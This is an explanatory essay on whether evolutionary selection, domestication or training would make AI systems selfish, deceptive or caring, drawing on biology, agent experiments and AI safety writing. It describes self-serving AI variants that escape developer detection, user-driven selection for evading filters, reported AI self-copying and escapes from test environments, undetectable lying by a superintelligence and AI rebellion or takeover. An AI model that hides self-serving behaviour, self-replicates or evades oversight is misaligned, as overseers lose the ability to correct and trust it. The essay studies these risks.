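In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection will make AI selfish even if nobody uses an evolutionary method. The biologist Richard Lewontin had identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies, and the copies resemble the originals. Hendrycks thinks AI systems already meet all three, because there are many of them, companies keep and copy the more successful ones, and new versions inherit features from old ones. He expects competition to favour systems that do more to preserve themselves and gain influence.

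Hendrycks also doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from advanced AI. An AI isn't related to its users, and if it becomes much more capable than they are, they may, like Hume's weaker creatures, have little to offer it in return.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense, defined by Lewontin's three conditions, includes dog breeding. The expectation of selfishness comes from a narrower sense, in which nobody decides who reproduces. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. This meets Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts.

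On one definition, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet this definition because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Engineers also copy good ideas from competing systems and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents and evolve gradually.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. They add that a very intelligent system might plan its own successors. Selection would then be neither blind nor under human control, and the traits it favoured would depend on the system's existing goals.

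Domestication can remove only traits that breeders notice. If self-serving variants of an AI leave 20 per cent more copies than docile ones, they will become more common unless developers catch and delete them.

| Variant | Share that developers catch in each generation | Copies left for each copy of the docile variant |
|---|---|---|
| Docile | None | 1 |
| Openly self-serving | 90% | 0.12 |
| Self-serving but hard to detect | 10% | 1.08 |

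The openly self-serving variant would soon disappear. The hard-to-detect variant would grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 120 generations. Developers could stop its spread by catching more than one in six of these agents.

Boudry and Friederich anticipate a similar objection, in which an AI that understands how people select it hides its selfishness. They reply that the AI would have to be selfish already, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The table has the same limitation, since it starts with a self-serving variant that is hard to detect. They also think a Darwinian account would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers finding a way to select against it, and they see no good reason to expect that. But the variant in the table only has to leave more copies and be hard to catch, which requires no planning. In 2009,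 Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller reported an experiment with light-emitting robots that competed for food. At first the robots' lights revealed where the food was. Later generations evolved to conceal this information, though never completely, and nobody would say that the robots meant to deceive.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, continued the debate in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems even very simple replicators reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception. One example is Tierra, a computer world from the early 1990s in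 which short programs copied themselves in a shared memory. Parasites soon evolved that had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't affect how easy they are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control cows. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that a system can be skilled without desiring power, but chess programs can only choose moves, so they are much weaker evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet.

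Another objection is that the original developer of an AI with public parameters can't decide which versions survive, because anyone can copy and modify it. Even if companies select for docility, users may later select for the ability to hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, as with medieval crops and dogs. If the results are harmful, he blames the people who wanted them.

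Some of this selection is unintentional. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people changed a breed without meaning to, by keeping the animals they liked. If users keep sharing whichever version still works after a filter changes, they may breed an AI that is good at evading control, even though none of them wanted an AI that evades control in general.

In July, Boudry published a shorter version of his case in the journal as *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Some arithmetic supports them. An AI that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then fail about 100 times in a million uses. Developers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent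 confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that relying on behaviour involves some risk, but points out that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics and also had only behaviour to go on.

The reply also cites recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. A reader of Boudry's essay raised a case in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These events show that humans can lose control of where an AI runs. They don't yet amount to evolution, which also requires the copies to vary, pass on their differences and compete over many generations.

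Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could tell when a system is close to that point. The question, in their words, is "Can this system become a lineage?" Regulators would check whether it can make new copies of itself, whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist in the copies, and whether it can modify them. They would also look for anything that rewards some versions over others, and for access to outside resources such as cloud computing.

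Control over evolving AI may be hard to recover once lost. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect attempts to eliminate such AI to antibiotic use, which leaves the most resistant bacteria to multiply. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe if some escape. He notes that defenders have held off computer viruses for decades and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites usually depend on their hosts, and a feral AI that could run its own computers would not have that reason for restraint.

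Boudry's deeper objection is that current AI has no interests that deception could serve. A moth's false eyespots deceive birds in a meaningful sense because moths with better eyespots left more descendants. Nothing comparable depends on whether a language model fools its user, so he thinks it only imitates deceptive people in its training data. This may be right about many of today's systems, but an agent doesn't need a stake in reproduction to want something. Stich's teenage runner wants his daily run whether or not it helps him have children. Training can also favour some behaviours over others within a single model, without competition between models, and an agent could acquire goals that way.

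### What breeders of tame foxes got

Both sides in this exchange ask whether selection will make AI selfish or docile, but a docile agent may not care about anyone. The best-known attempt to breed tame animals from scratch shows how hard it is to tell whether a docile animal cares about others.

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from Soviet fur farms for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment in Siberia, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). An experimenter offered each young fox food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated this every month until the fox was about seven months old. Typically, the researchers let no more than about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females breed. They did not train the foxes, and they limited the animals' contact with people, so that any tameness would be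 largely inherited.

Some foxes soon not only tolerated handling but whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, starting before they were a month old. These "elite" foxes made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by 1999. Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in a 2020 paper that the experiment didn't start with wild animals, because the founding foxes came from stock that Canadian farmers had already bred in captivity. That affects estimates of how quickly tameness can evolve from nothing, but the further change under Belyaev and Trut was still large.

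Selection for tameness therefore produced a positive desire for human company, which the foxes seem to have wanted for its own sake. Yet a fox can get all the company it wants from a person who is ill or miserable. This desire therefore isn't altruistic by May's test, which depends on who has to benefit for an agent to get what it wants. Belyaev's procedure couldn't have selected for concern about a person's welfare except by accident, because the experimenter never needed anything from the fox. Trut reported that several tame foxes escaped for days and then came back, but she also thought they couldn't have survived in the wild, so their return shows little about what they felt for people.

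Dogs have lived with humans for thousands of years longer, and researchers have come closer to testing them for concern. Joshua Van Bourg, Jordan Patterson and Clive Wynne (2020) shut the owners of 60 pet dogs in a box with a light door and had them call out as if in distress. Twenty dogs let their owners out. Only 19 opened the box when it held food, so many of the dogs that didn't free their owners may not have known how. But 16 dogs also opened it when the owner was calmly reading aloud, so most of the rescuers may simply have wanted to be with their owners. The dogs were more agitated when the owner sounded distressed, which could reflect concern or a wish to stop an upsetting noise.

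AI developers who keep the versions that users like are running a test much like Belyaev's. Boudry cites the obedience and helpfulness of AI systems, even to the point of flattery, as evidence of domestication. Flattery is an example of tameness without concern, because it pleases users whether or not it helps them. An agent that cared about users would sometimes have to tell them something unwelcome, and selection for approval would work against it. Breeders who wanted concern would have to reward agents for how people fared later, preferably in ways those people couldn't see or reward at the time. Even then, they might get agents that were merely good at predicting what the breeders would measure.

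Tameness could still last for a while after breeders lose control. A comment on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs, though more aggressive than pets, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from dogs that people bred. How long this lasts presumably depends on whether friendliness helps or harms dogs that breed on their own.

### Experiments with evolving agents

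Simulated organisms have evolved altruism, but mostly towards copies of themselves. In 2011, Waibel, Floreano and Keller evolved simulated robots that could keep food or share it with their group, and sharing evolved when relatedness exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune and colleagues, 2011) reports that when digital organisms had different ways of deciding whom to help, selection always favoured the most accurate available way of directing help to others with the same altruistic gene. This kind of altruism doesn't depend on punishment, so it could survive if punishment stopped. But it becomes more exclusive as its targeting becomes more accurate, and it would leave out humans entirely.

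In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Jane Wang and colleagues (2018) had groups of agents play two games. In one, apples grew back only if players left enough on the trees, and in the other, apples grew only if somebody spent time cleaning a river. Each agent learned from the apples it collected and from an inner reward, which a small network calculated from how all the players were doing. Selection acted on that network, so the agents could evolve to find other players' success rewarding.

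Cooperation did poorly when the researchers grouped agents at random and selected each agent's inner reward based on that agent's own success. It did much better when cooperative agents played mainly with one another, or when everyone in a group had the same inner reward and the researchers selected it based on the group's total success. These two conditions match the assortment and group selection described earlier. In the group selection condition, the researchers also acted as breeders, since they decided that the group's success should count.

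This kind of inner reward resembles the weight on others' payoffs in models of preference evolution. If it depends on how many apples a partner gets and not on how the partner responds, an agent would have as much reason to help a partner that couldn't repay it as one that could. Wang and colleagues studied the agents in the games where they had evolved, and didn't set out to test them with partners that couldn't repay help.

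In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) made an agent's concern for its partner depend on what it believes about that partner. Unlike tit for tat, their "Bayesian Reciprocator" uses everything it has observed to infer what others want and believe, and it values their payoffs only to the extent that it infers they cooperate in the same way. It can therefore handle games it has never played and forgive a partner that tried to help and failed. It beat tit for tat and other fixed strategies in evolutionary competitions, and sustained cooperation under a wider range of conditions.

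In a simplified version, the agent's weight on its partner's payoff equals the probability that the partner is a fellow reciprocator. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the agent gives if that probability is above 1/3. The rule has no term for the partner's strength, so the agent would keep helping a powerless partner if it believed the partner was a reciprocator. It would not help a partner whose disposition it couldn't judge, or one that had never had a chance to show that it reciprocates.

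The agent evolved in repeated games and in one-off games that others could observe. If neither repetition nor observers brought any return for helping, selection would disfavour the agent, because it would keep giving up payoffs to help while selfish agents didn't. As with the altruists in Bester and Güth's model, an individual's concern could outlast the conditions that favoured it, but its descendants would become a smaller share of the population.

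Populations of language models can evolve by passing on strategies. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a donor game in which recipients got twice what donors gave up. Donors could see how a recipient had recently behaved. After each generation, the half with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did less well and GPT-4o did worst. When agents could also give up some of their own resources to take resources from others, only the Claude groups benefited.

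Vallinder and Hughes added punishment to a game that already had reputations, whereas a removal test would take such incentives away. In the simplified model of indirect reciprocity described earlier, if recipients gain twice what givers give up, givers resist keepers only when they know a partner's reputation more than half the time. An informative test would let strategies evolve under observation, then hide the record from the agents and tell them it was hidden. If generous agents stopped giving, they had learned to protect a reputation. If they continued, the reason might be concern for others, but it might also be obedience to inherited advice.

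A later experiment weakened the threat of retaliation without removing it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and varied how likely a match was to end after each round. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit for tat can't resist players that always defect unless the chance of another round is at least a half. When that chance was only a quarter, Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating. OpenAI's model kept cooperating in nearly every round and lost heavily to opponents that exploited it.

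Gemini behaved here like an agent whose cooperation depends on being repaid. The OpenAI model behaved more like an agent that cares about its partner, or like a tame one that had learned to be agreeable and didn't adjust. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Selection within the tournament eliminated the OpenAI model, although it cooperated more steadily than Gemini.

Language models can play a game just once, which removes any chance of retaliation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play a public goods game this way, where contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with less. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20 per cent. This matches Bear and Rand's model of intuition, which predicted that agents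 that deliberate more give less when nobody can repay them. But GPT-4o and o1 also differed in training, and both are now several generations old. Neither evolved among partners that could watch or punish it, so the study shows how trained models behave without retaliation, but not whether cooperation that evolved under enforcement would survive its loss.

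## Whether evolved kindness would survive in a more capable agent

Nobody has yet watched an agent become far more capable than everyone who shaped it, so AI researchers have argued mainly from the human case about whether kindness would survive that change. They ask why people came to care about others, and whether a very different mind would too.

### The hope that social training produces kindness

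The AI safety researcher Nate Soares sets out the hopeful argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) before rejecting it. The argument is that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will develop gradually through training, perhaps among other agents that reward it for treating them well and punish it for crossing them. There may be only a few ways for a developing AI to do well there, and a common one might be to take kindness and respect for others' wishes into its basic aims, roughly as people did. It would only need to want others to get what they want, even if it didn't share human tastes in art or humour.

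The evidence for this comes from people, among whom sociopaths are still a minority. If caring about others were a handicap, more callous people should have left more descendants, and callousness should have become the norm. Callous people do worse because others can often tell when someone wants to make a deal but doesn't care about them. Like Frank's argument about honest emotions, this explanation works only if others can tell who cares. Sociopaths would also remain a minority if callousness were an advantage only while it is rare.

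Soares tentatively links the argument to "shard theory", an account of how values form as a mind learns from rewards. A reader of his essay pointed out that shard theorists mean learning within a lifetime, and consider evolution a bad model for AI. This makes human kindness harder to reproduce in an AI, because a child learns kindness from its family with the help of inborn drives, whereas an AI that learns from rewards starts with whatever rewards its programmers chose.

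### Other ways to be a good ally

Kind people presumably had more children because others were more willing to trust them and form alliances with them. Soares objects that an agent could get these benefits without being kind. It could build up a long record of honesty, let others inspect how its mind works, or merge with its allies on the spot. Humans couldn't do the last two, so selection could not favour them over kindness, but an AI might be able to do both.

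Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports him. Selection for trustworthiness can produce a habit of not considering what one might lose, and breeding foxes for tameness produced animals that wanted company.

The best reply to the essay comes from someone who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts. The reviewer agrees that recreating the pressures that made humans kind would be doomed, since nearly all the possible results are ruinous, but suggests that researchers could work out how human social instincts operate and build something similar without repeating the search that produced them. This plan no longer relies on kindness emerging by itself, but it requires a more detailed understanding of human instincts than anyone yet has.

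### The details of human kindness

An agent that adopts some of its partners' goals must still settle how far to adopt them, how long to stay patient, which kinds of cheating to resent and how to guard against fakers. Human ancestors settled these questions under particular conditions. Soares expects a very different mind to settle them differently, and thinks people might not recognise the result as kindness. People have learned to watch for the ways power corrupts humans, but it might corrupt an AI differently, with a trigger nobody knew to guard against.

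In Salahshour and Couzin's model, two agents that differ slightly in how much they care about their partners can behave identically until greater power makes cheating more profitable, and then only one cheats.

The same reader replied that ancestral conditions matter only through the minds they produced, so anyone who understood those minds could ignore the history. The reader also argued that the important and difficult task is getting an AI to care about others for their own sake at all, and that everyday human niceness is the wrong target.

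Another reader suggested a simpler aim for the AI, to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they have. Human concern for animals may already work like this, since people can want an animal to be free without sharing its tastes. A critic answered that the easiest way to make people more able might be to change them drastically, and that their present goals might not survive. Both suggestions reduce the human detail an AI would have to copy but do not eliminate it.

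### Empathy and the design of the brain

People may understand one another partly by using the machinery with which they understand themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain can easily cause something like pain in the person imagining it. Soares thinks this is plausible but not certain. An AI might have nothing closely corresponding to pain, or might represent people quite differently from how it represents itself. The same training that makes a child empathetic might then leave the AI unmoved by people's feelings, even though it could still predict them accurately.

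If empathy does depend on a particular design, AI developers could try to copy that design. The reader who wanted to study human instincts expects them to make some of the same choices anyway, because using one model for oneself and others is an easy shortcut and machine learning tends to find shortcuts. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain, has tried to specify what such an AI would need. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes a "Sympathy Reward", which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Programmers could write something like it into an AI's reward function, but Byrnes calls the task unsolved and warns that the same drive may have different effects in a mind that didn't grow up in a human body at human speed.

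### What happens when an agent thinks it over

Suppose an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless moves when it thinks about game theory. Soares suggests that if it notices the conflict, it might favour the game theory and replace its kindness with tools that bring the same benefits. Or its kindness might respond only to a smiling person in front of its camera. When it realised that distant people didn't prompt the same response, it could extend its kindness to them or dismiss the original response as a quirk. The stronger impulse won't necessarily win. For example, someone who enjoys mocking a rival group but has a faint doubt about it may think it over and stop.

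The shard theory reviewer replied that an agent that already values others for their own sake, and approves of doing so, will try to protect that value. Another reader asked what standard could lead it to discard a terminal value. An agent can use game theory to work out how to get what it wants. If the agent wants its partners to do well, a ruthless strategy that harms them doesn't bring the same benefits.

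This seems the strongest reply. Kindness evolved because it helped people have children, but that isn't why people are kind, and those who learn about its origin don't stop loving an adopted child. Reflection is therefore most dangerous to concern that is patchy or that the agent doesn't yet endorse. The reviewer agrees that it would be hard to give an AI a value it would reliably preserve.

Byrnes worries that if developers leave an AI free to revise everything, including the belief that torture is bad, nobody can predict what it will eventually want. But if they fix such values permanently, the AI can't improve on them and may handle radically new situations badly.

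### Kindness among equals

Human kindness also developed in groups where nobody was much stronger than all the others together, and where anyone who behaved badly might get caught. Byrnes went back and forth on how much this matters, and wrote both sides as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist.

When Byrnes is tempted to say something false, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist thinks he pictures this only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody could uncover, and then nothing would deter it from telling them. A wish for approval would be no safer, because such an agent could brainwash people into adoring it.

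The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily annoy them by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He takes pride in being honest, and getting caught matters to him mostly because it means he failed to live up to that. People can also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. No one can brainwash a cartoon character, so an agent that cares what the character would think has no reason to seek power over it.

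The pessimist argues more convincingly that pride may need occasional contact with real critics. People sometimes start to think or behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and Lee always had equals abroad. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way.

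The objection's prediction for an agent with no equals depends on how equals affect its concern for others. If they only teach the agent to care, its concern could outlast them, just as Stich's teenage runner still wants to run after giving up on the Olympics. If the agent also needs their approval and resistance to keep caring, its concern should fade once they are gone, even for those it was fond of. Even if the concern lasted, it might never have extended to the weak. For example, an AI that developed mainly among other AIs could be loyal to them and indifferent to people.

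However, human concern has sometimes spread to the weak. Byrnes thinks that people recognise one another by inborn cues such as faces, ways of walking and the sound of speech. These cues reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but many cases in between depend on experience. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading an essay, or because friends do. People can also stop empathising when it becomes unpleasant. Those who came to care about animals lived among other people who might admire them for it. An agent without equals could also come to care about weaker beings, but it would have no friends to encourage it.

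### Whether a little concern would be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI may plausibly be at least somewhat kind to people, as people are to animals. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a very powerful agent that could use all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth its share. Even a tiny weight on human welfare would make this worthwhile.

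Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that a slight concern would survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself. Even if it did, they argue, the AI's other preferences would distort it. If they could, people who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly edit them to suit its other tastes.

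An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could also go wrong in many ways. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

This objection applies even to an agent whose concern is terminal and permanent, because it is about what the agent thinks is good for people. Byrnes has a similar worry that if an AI had sympathy alone and wanted only for people to feel good, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He would therefore combine sympathy with pride in respecting people's preferences. An agent that gave weight to people's refusals would have a reason not to edit or drug them, whatever else it wanted for them.

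### Three ways cooperation could end

An agent that had cooperated for years might stop for any of three reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Why the agent stops | What has changed | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| It calculates that defection now pays | Its beliefs about detection, punishment or repayment | Wherever partners can no longer respond, even if helping takes very little |
| Its concern is outweighed | What it must give up in order to help | Where helping requires a large sacrifice |
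| It has revised or replaced its concern | What it wants | Potentially everywhere, even if partners are as strong as before |

The calculating agent has the most evidence behind it. The inequality for unequal partners predicts that such an agent will defect once its partner has little to withhold. Most cleaner fish scraped the skin of anaesthetised clients, and many students began to extort their partners once they could replace them. Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating when matches were likely to end quickly. The student evidence is less clear, because some students may have cared about their partners but cared more about the money.

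Batson's experiments are better evidence that concern can be outweighed, since students who sympathised with Elaine were less willing to take electric shocks in her place when they expected the shocks to be painful. Animals that abandon their young in bad years may be another example, if they feel concern for their young at all.

Byrnes describes a slower version, in which an AI wants a particular future and also wants to follow social norms. It might gradually change the norms until they allowed the future it wanted. His optimist replies that an AI with enough foresight to do this would notice the pattern and object to it, because it also cared about the norms.

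The evidence is weakest on whether concern for others would survive self-revision, because no animal or person can inspect and rewrite its own motives as an AI might. Training is the nearest human equivalent. Soldiers acquire concern for their comrades through rewards, and on Garson's theory that concern could fade once it was no longer linked to pleasure. People also change their aims after reading philosophy. Some become nihilists, while some effective altruists reason their way to helping strangers.

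An observer could easily confuse these cases. Suppose an agent drives its weaker neighbours off valuable land. If it would have left them alone when equally good land was available elsewhere, it may have cared about them, but not enough. A calculating agent would also leave them alone if evicting them took more effort than their land was worth, so the observer would have to see whether the agent ever gave something up for them. If it once made such sacrifices and now won't make even a small one, its concern has probably changed.

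### Hinton's AI mothers

Enforcement can restrain a calculating agent only while someone can enforce it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people will lose this ability because superintelligent AI will want to survive and gain control. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. He added, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." According to TechCentral.ie (2026), he has also contrasted AI mothers with AI assistants on the grounds that people can't fire their mothers.

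A mother is a sensible model, because parental care is the clearest case of evolved concern for the powerless. It also avoids the objection about equals, since a baby has never been its mother's equal. Hinton expects the concern to last because most AI mothers wouldn't want people to die, and so wouldn't want to remove the instinct. This is the same argument as the reviewer's reply to Soares, and it is reasonable for an agent that already cares. But Hinton says only "most", and an AI that did remove the instinct might be very powerful.

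The comparison has other limits. Even parents sometimes abandon their young. Children can also eventually look after themselves, whereas people might depend on a superintelligence permanently.

Hinton said he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct into AI, Entrepreneur reported. TechCentral.ie criticizes the metaphor as a substitute for an engineering answer to the problem of control. It also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that human maternal instincts are bound up with chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. That rules out a perfect copy, but Hinton needs only an AI that wants people to do well, by whatever mechanism. Carlos Montemayor and colleagues raise a more serious objection in a passage reproduced in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, where they argue that simulated emotion is strategic. If they are right, an AI's tenderness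 would be like a lobbyist's wish to please a politician, lasting only as long as it was useful.

Raising an AI well wouldn't by itself give it the instinct. In *Two paths forward*, part of an earlier series, Byrnes says that raising an AI in a loving human family isn't enough to make it safe.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a small simulated world in which a "mother" network teaches a "child" network which actions are acceptable to people who may need water, and then leaves. The child also earns a reward for its own task, and that reward can grow. If the child multiplied the value of each action by its acceptability, a large enough reward would outweigh its care for people. Neglecting a request has an acceptability of 0.2 and helping has 1, so in the simplest case the child would neglect people once its own task was worth more than five times as much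 as helping.

Balogh therefore used a veto, which blocks every unacceptable action whenever an acceptable one is available, however large the reward. In 486 test episodes, the protected networks did no avoidable harm. But the veto is more like a restraint than maternal love, because the child's own reward still ranks its options and the veto keeps it from acting on that ranking. Balogh has no general result on whether a child that could remove the veto would keep it, and didn't test a child more capable than its mother.

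An AI that did keep its concern could still care for people badly. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik recommends human caregivers as a model for alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, follows her in saying that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing independence. A system that catered to every wish might leave people passive, with nothing they cared enough about to work for. Rousse adds that ethical care requires accountability and non-domination, and a powerful AI's affection wouldn't guarantee either.

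### Bargains and institutions

If nobody knows how to build concern, developers could try to keep AI needing something from people. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose training AI to be risk-averse, so that it prefers a modest but certain payment to a gamble on taking over. A commenter on Byrnes's post cites an example in which risk aversion reduces the price of the AI's help from 2 per cent of the universe to $1.99.

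In a simple version of the bargain, x dollars are worth 1 − e^(−x/100) to the AI, so no amount of money is worth more than 1. A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| 50% | $69 |
| 90% | $230 |
| 99% | $461 |
| 99.99% | $921 |

The payments needed to prevent rebellion stay small even when it would probably succeed, but no payment is enough once success is certain. Byrnes objects that the bargain works only while people control what the AI can get. He imagines an AI that runs 100 copies of itself on servers around the world, paid for from 100 untraceable bank accounts. It would have no special reason to care about an offer of $500, because it could take what it wanted without risk. People could refuse to let AI act so independently, but he thinks that would mean giving up trillions of dollars' worth of work, so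 many would be tempted to allow it.

Institutions such as laws and courts are an alternative to individual bargains. They can protect weak individuals because many others will act together against an offender. A society of AIs with roughly equal power might police itself in the same way. But its rules would protect people only if some of the AIs wanted people protected or needed them for something. Otherwise, the AIs could keep their promises to one another and still treat people the way Hume's stronger species treats the weaker creatures.
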